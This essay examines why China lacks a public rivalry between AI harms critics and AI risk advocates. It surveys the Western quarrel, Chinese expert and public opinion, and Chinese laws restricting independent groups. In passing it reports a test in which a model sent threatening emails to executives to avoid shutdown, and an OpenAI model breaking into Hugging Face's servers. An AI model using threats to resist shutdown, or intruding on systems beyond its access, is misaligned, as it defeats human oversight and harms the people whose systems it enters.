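# Why China Lacks a Public Rivalry Between AI Harms Critics and AI Risk Advocates

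## The American and British rivalry, and what a feud needs

In the United States and Britain, two groups worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have quarrelled in public for years. AI harms critics focus on damage that AI does now, such as surveillance, discrimination, job loss and exploitation. AI risk advocates warn that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including loss of human control and human extinction. Western newspapers and researchers usually call these groups the AI ethics camp and the AI safety camp. Prominent members attack the other group's priorities, motives and funding in print and on social media, which goes beyond the disagreement found in most fields.

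Scholars in China write about both kinds of danger, yet no comparable feud is visible there. One explanation is that the Chinese state limits independent organisations and sets much of the public agenda on AI. Others are that China lacks the philanthropy that financed much Western work on catastrophic risk, and that researchers in state-linked posts have careers to protect. Some causes may have nothing to do with the political system. Judging these explanations requires a clear account of the Western feud, since they are meant to explain why China has no equivalent.

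### What each group worries about

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022) described the divide before the quarrel reached a wide public. Some teams studied privacy and bias, such as software that denies women credit limits it grants to men with identical records. Others studied alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and feared that existing methods of training and oversight would fail as systems grew more powerful. Piper noted that the two groups often worked on similar problems.

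The best-known harms critics include the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both led ethics research at Google, and the linguist Emily Bender. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the risk advocates' founding ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The advocates gained public influence in 2023, when the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined in their warnings. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where money and careers do the most good, funded much of the advocates' work.

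Roytburg and Miller name each group's standing complaint about the other. Harms critics make the "distraction argument", that talent, money and attention devoted to improbable future disasters do nothing for people AI already hurts, many of them in marginalised communities. Engineers make the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training.

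The force of the distraction argument depends partly on whether the danger is real, as Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He argues that money should go elsewhere if existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is the "ghost story" that the critic Meredith Whittaker has called it, but that silencing the people who study it would be a grave mistake if it is real. Harms critics answer that nobody can establish the probability. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the European group AlgorithmWatch, objects in particular to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. It argues that when even a one per cent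 chance of extinction is multiplied by countless future people, no present injustice can ever outweigh it. Häggström had already partly conceded this point by saying that he would rather not lead with the longtermist argument in public. He still thinks it valid, but the possibility that people now alive could die within years is, in his view, reason enough for concern.

The distraction argument also assumes a fixed supply of attention, so that a headline about extinction displaces one about bias. Häggström cites two early tests of this assumption. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources and found that AI ethics gained a good deal in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first encountered safety concerns showed more support for work on ethics problems. Neither result is conclusive. ChatGPT was new at the time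 and AI in general was gaining attention, and Grunewald published on LessWrong, a forum that risk advocates frequent.

### Three flashpoints

Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 began as a dispute with her employer. She co-led the company's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes a draft. Gebru and her co-authors warned about the energy and money used in training, abusive text in data sets too large for anyone to document, research effort drawn away from better approaches, and fluent output that fools people. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's bar for publication and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met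 certain conditions. Gebru said that Google had forced her out. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other supporters signed a letter of protest. Risk advocates had no visible part in the dispute, but it made Gebru one of the most prominent AI harms critics. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which gave her a base outside the large companies.

The two groups clashed directly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. The letter covers propaganda and job loss as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and its first reference is the "Stochastic Parrots" paper.

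Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written that paper, replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023). They agreed with several of the recommendations, including tools for telling real media from synthetic, but said fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They also said the signatories had overlooked exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the products can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the letter's publisher. The two sides' practical demands were closer than their tone suggests.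 The signatories wanted outside audits, liability for harm and oversight of the most capable systems, while the critics wanted firms to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with AI professors from Chinese universities. The company heads' signatures raised suspicion. The Los Angeles Times asked in the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy, and Häggström describes critics who thought it was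 meant to divert attention from the real issues. But Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had asked industry and governments to confront present and future risks together.

### Where the quarrel stands in 2025–26

The critics have softened their tone more than their arguments. Müller and Spielkamp, whose sources run to August 2025, write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they still hold that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist reasoning dominates. They also argue that such reasoning suits AI companies, because a future danger costs investors nothing today. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found many bold claims with little support, and urged a shift of attention from worst cases to how companies and institutions embed AI in society. They describe the public controversy as divided and polarised.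 Their sample is somewhat unfair to risk advocates, who make much of their case in books, preprints and blog posts that the review leaves out.

There is some movement toward common ground. The name of a new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, refers to both camps' concerns. The Future of Life Institute now also lists a Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which objects to companies replacing people in ever more roles and to power gathering in unaccountable institutions. Harms critics have long raised both objections, but that doesn't show that the declaration has won any of them over.

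### Two measurements of the split

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and the social effects of AI. They used hand-built keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They linked researchers who had written a paper together, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations are within the safety group or within the ethics group. If two groups of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be near 50%.

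The split may be much less clean than the 83.1% figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller class 51% of those 4,564 authors as "mixed" because their papers matched both safety and ethics keywords, though a single stray keyword is enough to put an author in that group. Yet the percentages they report (73.5% for safety researchers, 68.2% for ethics researchers, 83.1% overall) fit together exactly if every collaboration is sorted into safety, ethics or a link between them, with no separate category for mixed authors. They also stress that few people connect the groups, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. Random labels on the same network give 86.4%, so most of that concentration reflects how scientists in general collaborate.

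Co-authorship, in any case, records who works with whom. Biologists and historians seldom write papers together, and they have no feud.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first posted in March 2026, comes closer to measuring hostility. It covers 3,555 papers, 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engages with the other field, and again on how much it combines the concerns of both. Disengagement, in which authors ignore the other field or mention it in passing, accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Of the other 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 amounted to "radical confrontation", an effort to discredit the other side. Twenty-six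 of those 32 came from the ethics conferences. Häggström had formed the same impression in 2024. He set out to describe a symmetrical quarrel but found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

The scoring is rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not fully independent.

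They also found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undocumented training data and malicious use, and that both try to work out how a system can learn human values. But the fields approach these problems differently. On opacity, for example, ethics researchers tend to ask whether a person can understand and act on an automated decision, while safety researchers look inside the model to monitor and control it.

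The quarrel has been loud in public but has left almost no trace in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that their collection misses social media and forums such as LessWrong, and the flashpoints of 2020 and 2023 played out in open letters, newspapers and tweets. A search of Chinese journals that found no attacks would therefore prove little, since a search of Western journals would find almost none either.

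### Four ingredients of a public feud

The Western record suggests that a feud of this kind needs four things. The list is an analytical device, drawn from a single case to make the comparison with China specific.

- Two organised groups. Bodies such as DAIR and the Future of Life Institute give each position a name, a spokesperson and somebody to blame.
- Separate money or careers. Risk advocates have had their own donors. Harms critics have relied more on universities and, as Bender complained to MIT Technology Review, on the technology companies themselves. People who do not share a paymaster can attack each other cheaply.
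- Something to win by discrediting the other side. The prizes are headlines, grants and laws. Bareis and colleagues cite the Californian bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and which critics accused of steering American policy towards speculative threats.
- An open forum. Gebru announced her departure on Twitter, and the reply to the pause letter needed nobody's permission. Even so, Bender, who had tenure, spoke under her own name while asking MIT Technology Review to withhold those of her co-authors at Google, for fear of repercussions.

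These may not be independent, since groups have trouble organising where people can't speak freely. A feud also doesn't need equal zeal on both sides. If harms critics do most of the attacking in the West, the main question about China is why people there who write about present harms don't attack risk advocates.

### Two Chinese words and some names

Chinese vocabulary does not divide the subject the way English does. *Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so it can describe a network that keeps out hackers or an AI system that stays under human control. *Lunli* (伦理) means "ethics", and officials use it in the phrase "science and technology ethics". Neither word is the name of a camp, though whether the breadth of *anquan* helps to prevent a split is a separate question.

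The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public generative AI services. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) dates from February 2025 and is China's declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, works on AI safety and governance. Many of the other participants work at state-linked institutes, meaning universities, laboratories, academies and think tanks that depend on the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) for funds, posts or authorisation.

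## How people argue about AI risks in public in China

The observation that China lacks a feud over AI risk bundles together three claims:

- China has no organised, rival camps of AI harms critics and AI risk advocates.
- Nobody there publicly attacks the other camp's priorities, motives or funding.
- Chinese experts do not disagree about which dangers deserve attention.

Claims about organised camps, public attacks and disagreement each need their own evidence. Organised camps would be visible in associations, donors, conferences and circles of co-authors. Attacks would appear in newspapers, open letters and social media posts. Disagreement requires neither, because two experts can give incompatible answers without belonging to any group or mentioning each other. China could therefore have widespread disagreement without camps or attacks.

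Chinese experts do disagree about AI risks in public. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) describes one such disagreement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, was a distant possibility. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety.

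There is less evidence about organised camps. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (2021) examined who wrote about AI ethics on WeChat, China's most popular social media app. It found one environmental non-governmental organisation and none focused on AI governance, but its sample ends in 2020. Concordia AI now gives people who work on catastrophic risk a visible base in Beijing, but a single organisation is not evidence of two camps.

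No known statistical study of publications tests whether Chinese-language work divides into two camps. Roytburg and Miller's map of co-authors covers twelve conferences and can't substitute for such a study. For now, the claim that China has no camps rests on the absence of well-known organisations and spokespeople.

### What advisers and scientists object to

*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects doubts about AI from Chinese academics, engineers, officials and executives. Most of these doubts have little to do with the Western dispute between AI harms critics and AI risk advocates.

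Many of Fu's sceptics complain about waste. Wang Yong, an economist at Peking University, said some local governments think that continuing to develop traditional industries makes them look outdated. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee under the industry ministry, warned that local tax breaks and direct investment could create large overcapacity. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences saw no need for every province and city to pursue the same projects, and worried about bad debts.

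Xi Jinping had made a similar point in July 2025, when he asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Fu takes Wang's and Pan's remarks from a newspaper published on 29 August, more than three weeks after the People's Daily printed Xi's question. By then criticism of local waste carried little risk and may partly have echoed the leadership.

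Others object to hype. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, said enthusiasts inflate isolated successes and promise too much. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said large models were still far from being real production tools. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for AGI in Beijing, called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. *‘Giving machines a heart’* (Cai 2025) reports that he has also warned of "chaotic investment". Fu describes this scepticism as the prevailing consensus, citing a survey of experts by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That survey can't support a claim about 2025, because it appeared in March 2023, before China's first AI chatbot, and Fu concedes in a note that some of the experts may have changed their minds.

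Several of Fu's experts sound much like Western harms critics when they discuss jobs. Nie Huihua of Renmin University said AI benefits business owners, not workers. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writing about industrial robots, said technological progress has no trickle-down effect on employment. Li Tao of Beijing Normal University called for an "employment-first" strategy in Qiushi, the Party's main journal of theory. The economist Fan Gang likewise told a forum in Shenzhen in January 2026 that technological progress would bring "a series of shocks" to the economy (Zhou, 2026, *Experts call for better governance to deal with AI risks*).

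Fu also found people who warn of catastrophe. Yao spoke of "existential risks" from large language models and cited a test in which a model sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, fears that AGI will surpass human intelligence. Fu's collection therefore includes the concerns of both Western camps, but none of the people he quotes on jobs accuses Yao or Zeng of diverting attention from workers, and neither Yao nor Zeng belittles the concern about jobs. However, Fu took the quotations from separate articles and grouped them under his own headings, so we can't tell from his collection whether these people argue with one another elsewhere.

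His survey contains a Chinese version of the distraction argument. Zhu complains that public opinion has fixed on large models and neglected basic research. Some experts say the obsession with AI has drawn attention away from blockchain and supply-chain technology. But Zhu and these experts are worried about the neglect of other fields of research and industry, and they blame the boom in AI products.

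### Scholars on WeChat, the public on Zhihu

Advisers and professors are a small part of the public. Mao and Shi-Kupfer compared posts about AI ethics on WeChat and Zhihu, which have different users. WeChat lets people and organisations publish articles through public accounts, while Zhihu is a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students. They searched both for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", from the earliest posts in November 2014 to the end of 2020. After removing duplicates, promotions and plain news reports, they kept 395 of 1,173 WeChat articles, and 372 Zhihu posts, three answers to each of 124 questions. They coded each post by author, concerns raised, view of AI and recommendations.

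| | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group of authors | Researchers, 47.1% | General public, 65.3% |
| Saw mainly risks | 27.1% | 38.7% |
| Saw mainly benefits | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| Concern: responsibility when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Concern: privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Concern: bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Concern: humanity's future or nature | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Concern: inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
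| Concern: jobs | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Concern: human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The clearest division is between professionals and the public. Scholars, journalists and technology companies on WeChat wrote about liability, privacy and bias, and often cited European and American guidelines. Zhihu users wrote more about jobs and who would own the gains from AI. One argued that AI benefits humanity as a whole but concentrates wealth in fewer and fewer hands. Another reasoned in Marxist terms that capitalists would hold AI back, since people without wages can't buy what the machines make.

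The two groups also wanted different remedies. The most common recommendation on WeChat was that the state should set laws and standards (31.2%), while on Zhihu it was that people should learn and adapt (28.3%). Zhihu users had little faith in self-regulation by companies, an idea proposed mostly by the companies themselves.

The difference between the two platforms does not match the Western division between AI harms critics and AI risk advocates. Concern for humanity ranks fourth in the table on both platforms. Mao and Shi-Kupfer conclude that Zhihu users worried more about humanity's future, and the way people wrote about autonomy gives this some support. Zhihu users often imagined a conscious AI manipulating people, whereas WeChat authors had in mind doctors who rely too heavily on diagnostic software, or companies that exploit personal data. But fears of a future takeover and of unemployment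 appeared side by side on Zhihu, and WeChat authors frequently cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text for Western risk advocates, and the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI.

The figures need to be read with caution. Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe some percentages as shares of concerns and others as shares of articles. They compared their coding on only 20 posts from each platform, and each then seems to have coded one platform alone, so some of the contrast between platforms may come from the coders. Most importantly, they did not record whether writers attacked anyone, so their study shows that people emphasised different dangers but cannot confirm or rule out hostility between them.

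Their search terms also affect whose posts they find. They cite earlier research in which general talk about AI on social media largely followed the state media's emphasis on economic benefits, with little critical debate. Searching for "ethics" and "morality" naturally turns up more people who are worried. They acknowledge that it also misses posts about facial recognition or recommendation algorithms that never mention AI. It probably misses writers who discuss the dangers as a matter of *anquan*, too.

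Chinese users sometimes attacked companies. In 2018 Megvii, a Chinese AI start-up, was widely criticised for a video demonstrating a system that monitored schoolchildren's faces and emotions. The Ministry of Education later issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. However, most of the WeChat authors' examples of bias were foreign, such as Amazon's recruiting software that favoured men. The only Chinese examples of discrimination were commercial platforms that charged some customers more than others.

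Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed 20,037 posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025 on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter. Institutional accounts stressed compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and made particular use of satire. These posts were written after the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 clashes in the West, so the gap between officials and the public has outlasted the period that Mao and Shi-Kupfer covered.

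### Responses to the appeals of 2023 and 2025

The Western feud flared up around open letters, so Chinese reactions to the same letters could show whether China had a similar quarrel. The evidence for the March 2023 pause letter is indirect. Sheehan reports that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk grew quickly in the first half of 2023, but he links this to ChatGPT and doesn't mention the letter. In June, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum with Chinese and Western scientists on the safety of the most advanced AI.

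Chinese professors had signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That October, Yao wrote a paper with Hinton, Bengio and others, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired an official expert committee on AI governance. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

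Until November 2023, Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who had just founded an AI company, had concentrated on social problems such as deepfakes and bias, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). That month he proposed that at least a fifth of AI researchers work on safety, adding a concern about advanced AI to his earlier ones without having to change sides. One executive's case proves little about the field, but in the West at that time the same step would have drawn comment about which side he was on.

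Some of these statements may have been partly for show. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* raises the possibility that some experts speak up largely to be seen as among the world's far-sighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Gao's interest is neither recent nor shallow. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that an AGI able to improve itself would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures.

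In 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety put the number of signatories worldwide at more than 50,000. That total doesn't show how Chinese scientists or commentators received the appeal, so it isn't evidence for or against a rivalry in China.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the objection that slowing down hurts development

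In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). Days before the statement, the public had learned that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

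In *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, Hajdari (2026) wrote that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. She bases this on what the government was doing at the time and quotes no Chinese reply to the letter. On 17 July, Xi had told the World AI Conference that open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, was a "historic opportunity". The letter did attract notice in Beijing, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter listed it among the topics of its 23 September issue.

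Sharper reactions came that month, after Amodei published an essay of his own urging companies to slow down. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said American firms were nervous about Chinese progress and wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a narrative packaged to protect the interests of capital. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering". The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that allegedly copy American models.

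The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting, also cites a Global Times column that described Amodei's proposal as part of a "cold war" playbook. An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was probably not a reply to the proposal, though The Insider presents it as one. It came out the same weekend as Amodei's essay, and the quoted passages don't mention a slowdown. They are about countries that restrict access to technology in the name of national security.

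Li's accusation closely resembles Müller and Spielkamp's point that talk of distant catastrophe suits AI companies. Müller and Spielkamp want governments to deal with the damage AI does now, whereas Li infers that America is trying to preserve its lead. So people in China do publicly attack the motives behind warnings about AI, but in these reports they target American companies and officials, and they speak for national development.

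Chinese scientists made a more measured case at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 (date from Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). "Development is paramount," Gao told the forum, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post. He opposed general limits on progress but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. Xue, who chaired the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will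 cross the limits set for it.

Gao's position is hard to classify in Western terms. He has warned in print that AGI could be catastrophic, but he thinks it is far off and opposes a slowdown. Xue has co-signed warnings of extinction and also thinks companies should share their models openly, ChinaTalk reports. Specialists around the world disagree about whether that is safe for the most powerful models. On these questions, Chinese experts disagree about timing, openness and the cost of regulation. These disagreements all concern how to develop AI, which leaves little room for the Western debate over whose suffering should come first.

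### How much the missing objection shows

Nobody quoted in these reports objects that the warnings distract from surveillance, discrimination or exploited workers. Sheehan mentions that objection as part of the worldwide debate but does not attribute it to any Chinese critic. Scientists, trade researchers and state media do object that slowing down would hurt China's development.

The contrast partly reflects whom the journalists asked and what they asked about. The Global Times interviewed a telecoms analyst and two trade researchers about an American company's proposal. None of them was likely to speak for delivery riders or people wrongly refused loans by an algorithm. The Hong Kong panel brought together senior advisers to discuss the pace of development. People asked about either topic would talk about competition and growth, even if harms critics elsewhere in China were strongly objecting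 to talk of extinction.

The places where such complaints might appear are also hard to search. Mao and Shi-Kupfer had to use an outside search engine because WeChat's interface gives researchers little access, and they couldn't tell how the engine's ranking had affected their results. Censorship may also have removed some criticism. A better test would search Chinese-language posts from the weeks after each appeal for arguments about jobs, privacy and surveillance, as well as for the names of the letters.

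## Limits on independent organisations and open criticism

In the United States, a complaint about AI usually goes through several stages before politicians have to deal with it. Journalists report it, the people affected form or join a group, and the group raises money to sue companies or lobby for laws. Megan Garcia followed roughly this route. Her 14-year-old son killed himself in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She went to the press, and that October she sued the company with the help of non-profit lawyers. In September 2025 she testified before a Senate subcommittee, and a month later California adopted a law on companion chatbots that she had supported.

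In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes similar pressure from American digital rights organisations, labour groups and opponents of data centres, and argues that the Chinese state has dismantled the organisations that could exert it in China. Chinese law and police practice do obstruct people at nearly every stage between making a complaint and lobbying, though they sometimes divert people into official channels instead of stopping them.

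### Complaints and press coverage

Complaining is the easiest form of public criticism in China. Users post about fraud, bad products and lost jobs, and some posts cause national uproar. Nicholas Bequelin, a former regional director of Amnesty International, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that censors regularly fail to prevent uproars over food safety, corruption or medical malpractice. He thinks they aim to keep these outbursts from becoming a lasting memory of resistance, not to impose total silence.

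Censorship can also limit discussion of AI products. According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), crashes involving autonomous driving attracted wide attention online before censors removed posts about them. The article doesn't give the number of posts removed or identify who ordered the removals, so it's hard to know whether officials were protecting a favoured industry or platforms were being cautious.

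Reporters also work under pressure. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there, says in *Freedom of Expression* (2024) that local security personnel manhandled journalists from state broadcasters in March 2024 during a live report on a fatal gas explosion near Beijing. The Party-affiliated journalists' association then issued a rare statement of support for the press.

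Still, reporting on algorithms has had an effect. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation of food-delivery platforms, whose software kept shortening the time allowed for each order, which pushed riders to speed and run red lights. The story spread across Chinese social media, and within days the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, promised to give riders more time.

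### Forming a group

Riders or parents who wanted to keep up the pressure would need an organisation. The State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (1998) set the basic rules for membership associations. Founders must get approval from a supervising unit, a government department or authorised body responsible for the field, before they can apply to register with the civil affairs authorities.

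A new association also needs at least 50 individual members or 30 institutional ones, full-time staff, premises, and funds of 100,000 yuan if it is national or 30,000 yuan if it is local. The supervising unit reviews the association's annual report and helps investigate violations. The authorities can shut down a group that operates without registering and confiscate its property.

Under Article 13, officials should refuse an applicant if a group with the same or a similar scope already exists in the same administrative area and there is no need for another. DAIR and the Future of Life Institute both campaign on how society should govern AI, so an official applying this rule to them could easily decide that there was no need for both.

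Later changes have left most of this structure in place. The 2016 version of the regulations kept the requirement for a supervising unit's consent. The latest revision, from March 2026, deals mainly with mergers, closures and debts, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) and a summary in LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026).

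Some associations can register directly, without a supervising unit, and Beijing's model charter for social organisations allows for this. But a group that adopts the charter agrees to uphold the Party's overall leadership and set up its own Party organisation.

Supervision has also tightened over the past decade. In August 2016, new guidelines allowed Party committees to send representatives into larger groups to run Party activities, the Taipei Times (2016) reported. Under annual inspection rules in force since January 2026, officials check each association's funding sources and whether its activities match its charter, and associations must submit information on their Party work. The first unified rules for branch offices took effect in August 2026 and give existing offices twelve months to comply, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New Rules on Branch and Representative Offices of Social Organizations*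 (2026).

China nevertheless had about 329,000 registered social groups at the end of 2015, according to the Taipei Times. The rules on these groups limit their independence far more than their number, and don't cover every kind of organisation. Concordia AI, for example, is a social enterprise, and harms critics could in principle choose the same form. No comparable group of harms critics appears to have done so, and one that criticised the police would probably face trouble whatever its legal status.

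### Raising money

The National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. It bars charities from carrying out or subsidising activities that endanger national security or harm the public interest. Their purposes may include science, education and "other public interest activities", so the law does not exclude work on the harms of AI.

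A new charity can ask its founders, council members and members for money as soon as it registers. It needs a certificate to appeal to the general public, and can apply for one only after a year. It must post online appeals on platforms designated by the Ministry of Civil Affairs, and may also post them on its own website. People without a certificate must find a certified charity to raise money from the public for them. An American-style campaign that collects small donations while a scandal is still in the news would therefore need an established charity willing to raise the money.

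Money from abroad falls under the law on overseas non-governmental organisations (NGOs). According to NPC Observer's legislative history, *Foreign NGO Law*, the Ministry of Public Security was the principal drafter and the law took effect on 1 January 2017. According to ChinaFile's bilingual text, it applies to overseas foundations, social groups and think tanks, and the fields open to them include science and technology.

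An overseas group must register an office or file each temporary activity with the authorities before it can work in mainland China or fund anyone there to act for it, which matters for Western grants on AI risk. The law puts the police in charge of registration. It also bars overseas groups from conducting or funding political activities, as Hogan Lovells' *Law of the PRC on Administration of Foreign NGOs' Activities within China* sets out.

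The law allows foreign organisations to work in China if they keep to an approved subject and find an official partner. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) counts 728 registered offices as of March 2026. The 62 that opened in 2025 were the most in five years. But a foreign organisation almost certainly could not finance a campaign against police use of facial recognition.

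### Unions and delivery riders

American unions have been among the most persistent critics of AI at work. Chinese workers have a legal right to join and form unions, but the *Trade Union Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) puts all unions under the leadership of the Communist Party and makes the All-China Federation of Trade Unions the single national organisation. Every new union needs approval from the union one level above it, in a chain that ends at the federation, so no independent union can be lawful.

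One example is Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider in Beijing who ran a network of WeChat groups with thousands of members, helped riders in disputes and posted videos criticising the platforms. Police detained him in February 2021 on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence, and released him about eleven months later.

While the state detained the man who had organised the riders, it accepted part of their complaint and pressed the platforms to treat them better. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Worker Rights* (2022) records a legal amendment that let gig workers join the official federation, the publication of court cases on overtime, and new rules on managing algorithms.

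Wang notes that a Chinese court recently ruled against a company that had dismissed a man because AI now did his work. An individual can win such a case, but the government has imprisoned human rights lawyers who might otherwise build a campaign out of many cases. Experts can also advise officials, and Bequelin describes a long tradition of intellectuals influencing policy through internal channels. But Wang argues that such advice does not create a source of pressure outside the state.

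### Control or consent

Surveys suggest that Chinese people are content with AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Wang thinks nobody should take the Chinese figure at face value.

Wang's reason is that people form these opinions from information that the state has filtered. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. People who object in public risk reprisals. At a 2023 Halloween parade in Shanghai, police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the public never learned what happened to him. Wang also describes a feedback loop. AI surveillance makes it easier for the state to see activists finding one another, communicating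 and acting together, so the more such tools the state uses, the harder it becomes to organise against them.

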